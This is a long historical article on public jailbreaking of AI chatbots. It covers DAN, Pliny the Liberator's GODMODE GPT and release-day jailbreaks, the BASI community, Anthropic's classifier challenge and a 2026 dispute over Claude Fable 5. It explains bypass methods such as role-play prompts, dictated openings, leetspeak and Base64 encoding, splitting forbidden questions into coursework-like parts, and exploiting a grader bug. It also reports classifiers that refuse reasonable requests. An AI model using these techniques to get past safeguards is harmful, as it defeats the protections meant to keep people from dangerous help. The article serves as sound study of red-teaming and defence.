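# Public AI jailbreakers after DAN: Pliny the Liberator and GODMODE GPT

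## From DAN to GODMODE GPT, 2022 to May 2024

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give answers its developer trained or built it to refuse. People began writing jailbreaks for the chatbot ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and a community of hobbyists formed who traded them in public. Its best-known member goes by the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator (earlier Pliny the Prompter) and posts jailbreaks of new models within hours or days of release. In May 2024, Pliny put a ready-made jailbroken version of ChatGPT, called GODMODE GPT, on OpenAI's website, where it stayed up for a few hours.

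### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. During this stage, called pretraining, it acquires grammar, facts and skills, along with a fair amount that its developer doesn't want it to repeat. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, and refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Both commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The knowledge stays in the model, but the training changes how likely the model is to give it out when asked.

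Many developers also add classifiers, separate and smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. All of these measures are called "guardrails". A jailbreak has to get past whichever guardrails the developer has installed, and a trick that works on refusal training may fail against a classifier.

In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT would not explain how to pick a lock, on the grounds that it was illegal. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* that it sometimes explained the tools and steps in an enthusiastic tone when a user first asked it to play a villain's confidant. The word "jailbreak" for such workarounds comes from owners of iPhones and similar devices, who used it for bypassing the manufacturer's restrictions to install their own apps.

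In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt defined a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. The attacker uses an ordinary chat window and cannot see the model's parameters. An attack succeeds if the model answers the question, whether or not the answer is correct, so a high success rate shows that refusals failed but not how much useful help the attacker got.

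### DAN and the people who collected prompts

The DAN prompt, short for "Do Anything Now", made jailbreaking famous. Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They're Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* calls it the earliest known jailbreak of a GPT model, though users had found other ways round ChatGPT's refusals within a day of its launch. DAN needs no technical skill. The user tells the chatbot to play a character free of the usual rules, repeats several times that the character need not obey them, and then asks the character the forbidden question. To refuse, the model has to drop a role the user has just clearly told it to play. Some versions added a game in which the character lost points for every refusal.

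As older versions stopped working, Reddit users wrote new ones. The author of one, "DAN Heavy", told Inverse that he wanted to move jailbreaking forward. In early 2023, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, created a website called Jailbreak Chat. He collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own, and visitors could submit more and vote on how well each one worked. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, users got it to produce prohibited answers within two days, according to Vice.

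An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz at the time that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but would warn, suspend or even ban users who kept sending prompts that broke its policies. Greg Brockman, the company's president, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak posts and wrote that OpenAI was considering a bounty program or a network of "red teamers", people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually with the owner's consent.

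*Do Anything Now*, by Shen, Chen and colleagues, gives the fullest picture of this early scene. The study was first posted in August 2023 and later extended to cover prompts up to that December. The researchers drew on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites (including Jailbreak Chat) and two public datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by the labels users had attached, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass", and had people check a sample. Of the 15,140 prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks, or about 9 percent.

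Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, and only 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The study also reports 131 "communities", which are clusters of similarly worded prompts rather than people, grouped by how many character edits turn one prompt into another. Nine in ten of these clusters held fewer than nine prompts. Among the large clusters, the one containing DAN and its close variants was the earliest and the most widely spread. The cluster's first prompt appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and it stopped spreading after October, perhaps because OpenAI kept patching against it.

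A new family of jailbreaks typically surfaced on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, on average 23 days later. One cluster that started on Discord took much longer, 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues read the comments and found users explicitly asking one another not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Their worry makes sense, since a developer can train against a prompt once it has a copy.

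To test how well such training worked, the researchers put 390 forbidden questions to six models, using 55 prompts from the 11 largest clusters. On GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free ChatGPT, the average jailbreak got an answer 69 percent of the time and the best one nearly always. Even with no jailbreak, the model answered 41 percent of the questions, which included requests for legal advice and campaign material that it often answered anyway. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, about 71 percent of the prompts succeeded less than one time in ten. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 48 to 86 percent. OpenAI's update seems to have blocked particular wordings but not the idea behind them. Three external safeguards that screened inputs or outputs cut success rates by 9 percentage points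 at most.

### May 2024

Unlike the secretive Discord users, Pliny, who founded the Discord community BASI PROMPT1NG, publicly posted working prompts in full. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its most capable model to date, at about 10:30 am Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 pm the same day. VentureBeat (2024) reported that with the prompt pasted in, ChatGPT would write explicit song lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray, both of which it otherwise declined to do.

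Posting a jailbreak openly gives the developer the prompt at the same time as everyone else. Academic researchers mostly followed responsible disclosure, which means telling the developer about a flaw first and allowing time to fix it before publishing. Wei and colleagues, for example, sent preliminary results to OpenAI and Anthropic, coordinated with both before publication, and left the exact wording of their strongest attacks out of the paper. Pliny told VentureBeat that most AI companies recognize open posting as a "public service".

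VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI had patched the May 13 jailbreak. In the interview printed below that statement, Pliny said that none of Pliny's jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that a few retries or a couple of changed words would get a supposedly patched prompt working again. Both accounts can be true if the patch was like the one of November 2023, which failed against light rewording. This may also explain why Pliny was willing to post everything at once, since a jailbreaker who can repair a prompt in minutes loses little when the developer learns of it.

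GODMODE GPT followed on Wednesday, May 29. It was a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with standing instructions and can share by link. Most custom GPTs were harmless. One user interviewed by the Daily Dot had loaded his with newly unsealed court documents about Jeffrey Epstein and told it to act as an expert on the case. OpenAI shut that one down too, after its systems flagged some of the requests as violations. The company told Gizmodo that it looked for offending GPTs using automated systems, human review and user reports.

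Pliny put a jailbreak in the standing instructions. In the announcement on X, Pliny said that GODMODE GPT had a "built-in jailbreak prompt" that got past most guardrails "out-of-the-box". Until then, anyone who wanted a jailbroken ChatGPT had to find a prompt, paste it in, and often try several before one worked. GODMODE GPT let people follow a link and ask a question without needing to see or understand the prompt.

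Before Pliny, people on prompt-sharing websites had started to bundle a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a service, as Shen and colleagues noticed in late 2023. Pliny's version ran inside ChatGPT, on OpenAI's newest model, which made it easier to reach. It was also easier to stop than a prompt that thousands of people had read on X, because OpenAI could delete the page from its own site.

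OpenAI removed GODMODE GPT within hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024), the removal came after the post had spread on X and the news site Futurism had written about it. The technology site BGR reported that OpenAI told Futurism it knew of the GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies". Futurism's staff had by then tried GODMODE and obtained, among other things, help with hot-wiring a car. Pliny's screenshots showed more dangerous output, including instructions for making drugs and an incendiary weapon. BGR's writer remarked that a patient person could probably have found the same material online without a chatbot.

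The May 13 prompt dictated the format of the answer and required leetspeak, a style of spelling that replaces letters with digits and symbols that look like them. GODMODE probably worked similarly, since screenshots showed altered spelling in both the question and the reply. Tom's Hardware said Pliny might simply enjoy leetspeak and have broken the guardrails some other way. Futurism asked OpenAI whether the spelling had bypassed the guardrails but got no answer.

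### Why such inputs work

Wei and colleagues proposed the leading explanation for jailbreaks almost a year before GODMODE. In their account, refusal training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe. A jailbreak can set the first two goals against the third. Suppose the user asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model complies because the instruction is harmless by itself and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. In the model's pretraining text, a refusal would be very unlikely after such an opening, so the model continues into the forbidden answer. To test whether the phrase mattered, Wei and colleagues replaced it with a bare greeting, and the success rate on GPT-4 fell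 from 22 to 6 percent. DAN also exploits competing objectives, through its dense instructions for playing a character and its demand that answers begin with the character's name.

Mismatched generalization happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a capable model can understand and act on requests in forms that its refusal examples didn't include. The paper's main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 learned it in pretraining, but its refusal training had probably never included a harmful request written that way. Leetspeak, Morse code and translation into less common languages exploit the same gap.

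The researchers tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own red teaming. A selection of the results, as the share of requests the model answered:

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 0% |
| Dictated opening phrase | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on the usual phrases of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Most popular role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat | 75% | 0% |
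| Several devices combined | 94% | 81% |

Competing objectives would explain GODMODE's dictated answer format, and mismatched generalization would explain its altered spelling. The results in the table are a reason not to give the spelling too much credit, though. Leetspeak alone got GPT-4 to answer three of the 32 requests, compared with one when no jailbreak was used. Combining techniques from both categories got it to answer 30. The Claude results show that training a model against one kind of attack can leave it open to others. Anthropic had apparently trained that model to refuse harmful role-play, and the role-play prompt failed every time, but other attacks succeeded.

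Wei and colleagues took a role-play prompt from Jailbreak Chat that never worked on GPT-4 when the user typed it in, and put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's first message. It then succeeded on 53 percent of the requests. GODMODE, a custom GPT, also kept its jailbreak in standing instructions, which may have made the jailbreak more effective as well as more convenient.

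All of this is reasoning by analogy, since Wei and colleagues tested the spring 2023 version of GPT-4, not GPT-4o or anything Pliny made. They also conceded that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they had no access to the internals of commercial models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood" and the two-part account as a prominent hypothesis. Even so, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) both use that account to sort attacks.

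This account implies that a model can be too weak for some jailbreaks to work on it. GPT-3.5 fell for role-play more readily than GPT-4 did, but it could not read requests in Base64 and mostly gave muddled answers to them. In *Jailbreak Paradox*, a work in progress from June 2024, Rao, Choudhury and Aditya built a theorem on the way jailbreaks depend on a model's abilities. They argue that if one model does at least as well as another at every task and better at one or more, the weaker model can never detect every jailbreak of the stronger one, because an attacker can always write the jailbreak in terms of a skill that the weaker model lacks.

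They illustrated the point by machine-translating three known jailbreaks, including a leetspeak prompt of Pliny's, into Tamil and giving them to three models. Llama-2, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and alter) with hardly any Tamil, did not understand the Pliny prompt. A version of Llama-2 with extra training in Tamil repeated only the first part of it. GPT-4o understood the request, kept to the format and wrote in leetspeak, but did not give the harmful instructions. Three translated prompts, with one answer from each model to each, can show that a weak model sometimes misses what a strong one understands, but not how often, and they reveal almost nothing about how well Pliny's English original worked.

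Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provided much firmer evidence on the role of ability in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They ran 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models and measured how far each model's scores on science questions dropped. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost a third of its performance on average, in large part because it failed to decode the more elaborate ciphers. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost under 8 percent. Zhu and colleagues use leetspeak as their example of an easy cipher. The best models now had little trouble reading disguised text, but getting it past a classifier had become an obstacle. When Zhu and colleagues tried the jailbreaks on harmful biology requests, Anthropic's deployed classifier blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time.

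## Release-day jailbreaks and the BASI community, June 2024 to May 2026

After OpenAI took down GODMODE GPT, Pliny went on publishing jailbreaks as plain prompts. Within hours or days of a new model's release, Pliny usually posts a "jailbreak alert" on X, with screenshots of the model answering requests it should have refused. The prompt then goes into Libertas, a public collection that anyone can copy from.

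Pliny can work this fast partly by reusing old material. In Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast interview that also featured a collaborator called John V, Pliny described specializing in universal jailbreaks, techniques that each unlock a whole class of prohibited answers. These are usually templates or short series of prompts that Pliny can adapt to a new model. Pliny had earlier told VentureBeat that the first things to check in an unfamiliar model are whether it will role-play, how it writes poems, whether it can translate or decode text, and what its system prompt might contain. The rest is trial and error in an ordinary chat window, which Pliny called "99% intuition".

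In May 2024 Pliny listed GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku among the easiest products to jailbreak. DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot were among the hardest, because their filters wiped the whole conversation.

Developers can also train their models to resist the prompts in the public collection. Pliny told Latent Space that they do, and that a decorative dividing line from the prompts had begun appearing in unrelated WhatsApp messages. If so, some model was trained on the prompts, though not necessarily deliberately, since pretraining data includes a great deal of public text.

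### GPT-OSS, August 2025

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, at 10 am Pacific time on August 5, 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming*, the smaller model could run on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory, while the larger needed 80 GB. OpenAI published its own jailbreak tests alongside the models, so this release is useful for comparing a developer's claims with Pliny's.

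To run the tests, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests that its models should refuse, and had another model grade the answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* gives the share of answers that were not unsafe, with the company's closed model o4-mini for comparison:

| Kind of request | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Violence | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
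| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Sexual content | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.4% |

OpenAI concluded that both models were "relatively robust to known jailbreaks". They did worse at obeying the system prompt when a user tried to override it. In one test, the system prompt forbade a phrase that the user tried to extract. The larger model withheld the phrase 78 percent of the time and the smaller one 64 percent, compared with 92 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that developers building on GPT-OSS might therefore find the system prompt a weaker defense against jailbreaks.

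Pliny posted an alert within hours. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reproduced the post, dated August 6. In it, Pliny announced "OPENAI: PWNED" and "GPT-OSS: LIBERATED" and listed four kinds of output: methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware.

The alert and OpenAI's scores are compatible. OpenAI tested existing jailbreaks, and even a score of 98 percent means about one attempt in fifty succeeds. Pliny could write new prompts, retry them and post only the successes. The post included no success rate or expert check of the answers, so it is evidence that the refusals could fail, but not that the instructions for making VX were correct or complete.

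It is also less clear what a jailbreak adds when a model's weights are open. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could train the models further (fine-tune them) until they stopped refusing, and that it could not then revoke access. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's own researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal safety group judged that even this version stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold. Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the work, and OpenAI acted on 11. If the judgment was sound, a prompt that only gets past refusals should not push the model over that threshold either. Pliny's malware is clearly within the scope of OpenAI's tests. VX is a less certain case, because the threshold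 covers chemical weapons but most of the tests concerned biology.

OpenAI staff also used jailbreak prompts to get around the refusals of three Chinese open-weight models when comparing them with GPT-OSS on biological questions.

On release day OpenAI opened a red-teaming contest on the competition site Kaggle, with $500,000 in prizes. Weedon (2025) explained in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities, meaning ones nobody had yet identified. Pliny published the finding instead of submitting it privately. Responsible disclosure would have achieved less here than with ChatGPT, because OpenAI could train a more resistant version but could not patch the copies people had already downloaded.

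### BASI and BT6

Pliny told VentureBeat that BASI PROMPT1NG began with "a handful of Twitter friends" who had found Pliny through early posts about hacking prompts. They challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of custom GPTs and made up red-teaming games. The name seems to come from "Benevolent ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which Pliny gave as the group's ultimate aim. The group's more immediate aims were to teach prompt engineering and jailbreaking and to advance red teaming.

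The server's founding date is uncertain. VentureBeat puts it in May 2023, but in the same article, from May 2024, Pliny reports starting to jailbreak about nine months earlier, around August 2023. The games also suggest a later date, since OpenAI didn't introduce custom GPTs until November 2023. The server may have existed before its members took up jailbreaking, or one of the dates may be wrong.

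Membership figures also conflict. The reported total was over 15,000 in spring 2025, about 40,000 in Latent Space's December 2025 interview, and more than 20,000 in a 2026 count. The 2026 count may repeat an older figure or count members differently. The page for Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* calls the server the "Bossy Discord", a mishearing of BASI. It also credits John V as a co-founder, whereas VentureBeat mentions only Pliny.

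One of the podcast's hosts wondered how many members only read. John V had no figure, but said that several AI security startups "actively scrape that server" to build their products. The server also hosts small competitions and giveaways. Pliny said that partners had to agree to make everything open source, and that people had come back to thank the community for teaching them to jailbreak.

BT6, a smaller offshoot, has 28 members in two cohorts and vets them for skill and integrity. It takes paid work testing whole systems, including the email accounts, browsers and other tools a company connects to a model. Pliny gave the example of stopping an AI agent from leaking someone's credit card number. The group avoids contracts to change a model's personality or make it refuse more, and recommends fixing the surrounding software before retraining the model.

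Latent Space summarized BT6's principle as taking no interest in work whose data it could not publish. In the interview, John V described a looser policy, saying "we're open source up until we can't be." If a client with a new system insists on secrecy, he said, the group would rather test the system than walk away.

### A grant, a ban and a contest

In August 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave Pliny a grant, and in 2025 *TIME* magazine put Pliny on its TIME100 AI list of influential people in the field. Pliny told Latent Space that grants and donations were welcome but that getting rich was never the goal.

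OpenAI's treatment of Pliny was less consistent. In May 2024 Pliny said that AI companies had issued several warnings but no bans, and that those who had been in touch were "quite impressed". OpenAI banned Pliny's account in 2025 and later reinstated it. Its policy had allowed such bans since DAN was circulating.

The contest HackAPrompt 2.0 let jailbreakers attack AI models with permission. Its organizer, the teaching site Learn Prompting, first announced five tracks, from beginners' exercises to attacks on AI agents, and $100,000 in prizes. Pliny and the organizers also made a "Pliny track". Pliny's only condition was that the organizers publish the data. HackAPrompt put a dataset of about 16,900 rows on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and last updated it in July 2025. Pliny had made the same request of Anthropic in February 2025.

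### Anthropic's challenge, February 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented Anthropic's new defense against universal jailbreaks, naming DAN and Pliny's "God-Mode" as examples. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to make a weapon needs reliable, detailed answers at nearly every step and cannot tell when one is wrong, so a jailbreak that unlocks a single question is far less useful to them than one that works throughout.

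The defense starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, high-school chemistry is allowed, but help with purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model without refusal training writes example questions and answers for each category. The researchers vary these by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then train two classifiers on the results, one to check the user's messages and the other to check the model's output.

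The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, a word or piece of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops there. During training, the researchers penalize wrong estimates at every position, which pushes the classifier to recognize harm early. The estimate they train is a mixture:

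(1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Starting with the current estimate keeps training stable, and the later move to the highest estimate matches real use, where one alarm is enough to end the answer.

A user might get around this arrangement by first setting up a code with the model, so that its answer looks innocent to anyone who has not read the question. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

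Anthropic tested a prototype privately before the public challenge. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it in total, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all of their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

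Pliny's God-Mode was not among the attacks that got furthest, many of which rephrased questions to seem innocent or produced very long answers that happened to score points with the grader. The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product. An improved version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and used 23.7 percent more computation. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to under 5 percent.

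The public challenge ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, and had eight questions about chemical weapons that participants had to pass in order. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so the total may leave out anyone who failed it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On February 9, The Decoder reported a post by Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, saying that someone had passed them all, but without a universal jailbreak. By the end, four entrants had passed, including a team of two. Anthropic judged the team's jailbreak universal and another entrant's borderline. HackerOne, which handled the bounties, says in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two entrants used several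 jailbreaks each. Anthropic had offered $10,000 for the first pass and $20,000 for the first with a universal jailbreak, but it rewarded all four entrants, paying $55,000 in total.

Ciphers were among the most successful methods, even though Anthropic had trained the input classifier against codes. The company noted that the challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the defense.

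Pliny's part in the challenge ended in a dispute. Pliny told Latent Space that after about four levels with a modified GODMODE template, the page stopped showing new questions. Pliny kept resubmitting the old answer, and the grader kept accepting it until the final message appeared. Pliny then explained on X what had happened and posted a recording.

By Pliny's account, Anthropic replied that it had fixed an interface bug, that its servers showed no winner so far, and that everyone was welcome to keep trying. Pliny, now back at the first level, refused to continue unless Anthropic published the data it was collecting from unpaid volunteers. Anthropic added the cash prizes on February 5 but did not release the data, and Pliny stayed out.

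Pliny's demand had some merit, because participants had supplied thousands of hours of work and other researchers could have used the results to build defenses. Pliny was willing to accept a delay before publication. But a full release would have contained the winning attacks and any information about chemical weapons they had extracted. Anthropic published the winners' names and a general description of their methods.

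Pliny also called the grader unreliable, saying it accepted some bad answers and rejected some good ones. Anthropic found that the grader had refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, rising to 10 percent on the fourth question, and that rerunning it would have changed 0.26 percent of outcomes. The 0.26 percent figure seems to cover mainly these refusals, so it may not show how often the grader made the errors Pliny described. Anthropic's published results do not mention the interface bug.

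One of the podcast's hosts thought Anthropic had unfairly changed the criteria by asking for the same jailbreak on all eight levels. Pliny doubted that "one jailbreak" meant much when the wording changed with each question and the conversation ran over several messages. The programmer Simon Willison had also criticized the standard, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal "concerning gaps". Sharma and colleagues illustrated the reason for their standard with a rough model of a process with many steps. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6 percent. Willison's objection is stronger when someone already knows most of the process and needs help with just one step.

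Later contests still sought universal jailbreaks but were less open. In May 2025 Anthropic began an invitation-only bug bounty to test the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it also asked for reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and public forums that drew out information about biological threats. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thanked HackerOne's red teamers and the British and American government AI institutes, among others, for attacking the next version of the classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first vetted applicant to get answers to five biology questions with one prompt.

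### From prompts to tools

Around the end of 2024, when Anthropic's feature for letting Claude operate a computer was new, Pliny was already using Claude to attack other chatbots. Pliny would give a jailbroken Claude a link to a chatbot, and Claude would help break it through its ordinary interface. This made Pliny see a danger that one jailbroken agent (an AI that carries out multi-step tasks) could split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and hand them to other agents. John V told Latent Space that Pliny had posted about this eleven months before Anthropic reported attackers using Claude in that way.

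Others were automating jailbreaks too. Some participants in Anthropic's private test used language models to help write their attacks, and Sharma and colleagues used a model to generate new jailbreaks to train the classifiers.

In May 2026 Pliny credited an agent with breaking DeepSeek v4 in six minutes. Such an agent is meant to take over the trial and error that Pliny used to do by hand. The six minutes are Pliny's own figure, and the figure isn't comparable to the four hours that GPT-4o lasted in 2024, which ran from the model's release rather than from Pliny's first attempt. Even so, if an agent can do the searching, a release-day jailbreak depends less on one person's intuition and free time.

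Pliny's tool OBLITERATUS is meant to alter open-weight models so that they no longer refuse requests, which would make jailbreak prompts unnecessary. A developer can train its next model against a published prompt, but it cannot recall altered copies that people have already downloaded.

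## Claude Fable 5 and the withheld jailbreak, June to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Pliny announced a jailbreak of it the next day. On June 12 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut the model off for everyone until July 1. Anthropic attributes the shutdown to a report by researchers at Amazon, though the timing made it look as if Pliny had caused it. On July 24 Pliny announced another technique and, for the first time on record, withheld it.

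### The model and its guardrails

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer guardrails, went to a small number of trusted organizations to defend software against attack, in a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5's guardrails had to keep the public from using those abilities.

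Fable 5's safeguards relied heavily on classifiers. When a classifier blocked a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In cybersecurity, the classifiers blocked plainly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders ask for. They also blocked some requests that were probably harmless, a "safety margin" that Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The wider margin meant that a jailbreak could get partly past the classifiers without reaching anything dangerous, but it also meant that users had more reasonable requests refused.

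Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organizations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking these guardrails. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company expected some jailbreaks to work. It aimed to make them either narrow or very hard to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to study the ones that succeeded.

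### Pliny's screenshots

On June 10, Pliny posted that Fable 5 had been "liberated" and included screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* lists the screenshots' subjects as cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny also published a text of about 120,000 characters, said to be the model's system prompt.

Pliny had used a group of AI agents to make many attempts at once and find where the classifiers reacted. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) describes several of the methods, including disguising words with unusual characters and wrapping a request in a story. By Pliny's account, the most effective method was to break a forbidden question into parts and ask about each in academic language, so each looked like university coursework. A jailbroken copy of Opus 4.8 then put the parts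 together. Pliny had warned about this kind of splitting after the earlier experiments with Claude.

Onlookers asked which model had written the answers, because this method made it hard to tell from the screenshots. Fable 5 might have written a given answer, Opus 4.8 might have written it after a classifier blocked the request, or the jailbroken Opus 4.8 might have assembled it afterwards. Botcrawl, a minor technology site, thought that some of the screenshots showed the system switching away from Fable 5 when it detected a sensitive topic. A log of which model produced each reply would have settled the question.

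Users also had a more general reason to be unsure what they were seeing, because at launch Anthropic didn't show them when it was restricting the use of Fable 5 for developing frontier language models. The company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It later told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the restriction visible. The restriction didn't concern weapons or hacking, so it probably didn't affect Pliny's results.

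Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems. It had examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 did not produce some of them and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which Anthropic called a well-known weakness of nearly all language models. The classifiers run separately, so talking the model out of a refusal does not switch them off. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous material.

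Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. In the usual sense, it means getting a model to answer after it has refused, as DAN did. Anthropic counted only attacks that beat its core safeguards and gave real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny may well have met the first standard but not the second.

Anthropic's answer addresses the splitting of questions less well. If each part looked like coursework, the classifiers may have worked as designed every time and still let through the material for a forbidden answer. This matters less if the jailbroken Opus 4.8 could have supplied the parts itself, which the screenshots can't rule out, because Pliny then wouldn't have needed Fable 5.

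### The Amazon report

Amazon's researchers used a much simpler method. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) describes it, drawing on a blog post by Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic had asked to review the report. The researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known vulnerabilities. It refused to review the code for security issues but wrote patches when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. An attacker could use the same request, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 also produced code in one case showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

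Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the government. The blog mjtsai (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that his conversations with officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, prompted the export controls. Kahn could not find out why Amazon had tested the guardrails or when it first contacted Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often asked for its advice on security risks and that it kept those discussions private.

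The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Under US export rules, giving a technology to a noncitizen counts as an export even inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

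The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for vetting such models before release.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and at first it could only infer which jailbreak the government meant. By June 30 it said the Amazon report had led to the order. Administration officials also pointed to Amazon's work when explaining the decision to the press. Neither side cited Pliny, whose post had been public for two days by then.

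### How serious was it?

Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's results with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the one exploit. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique had entered the safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work, but had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

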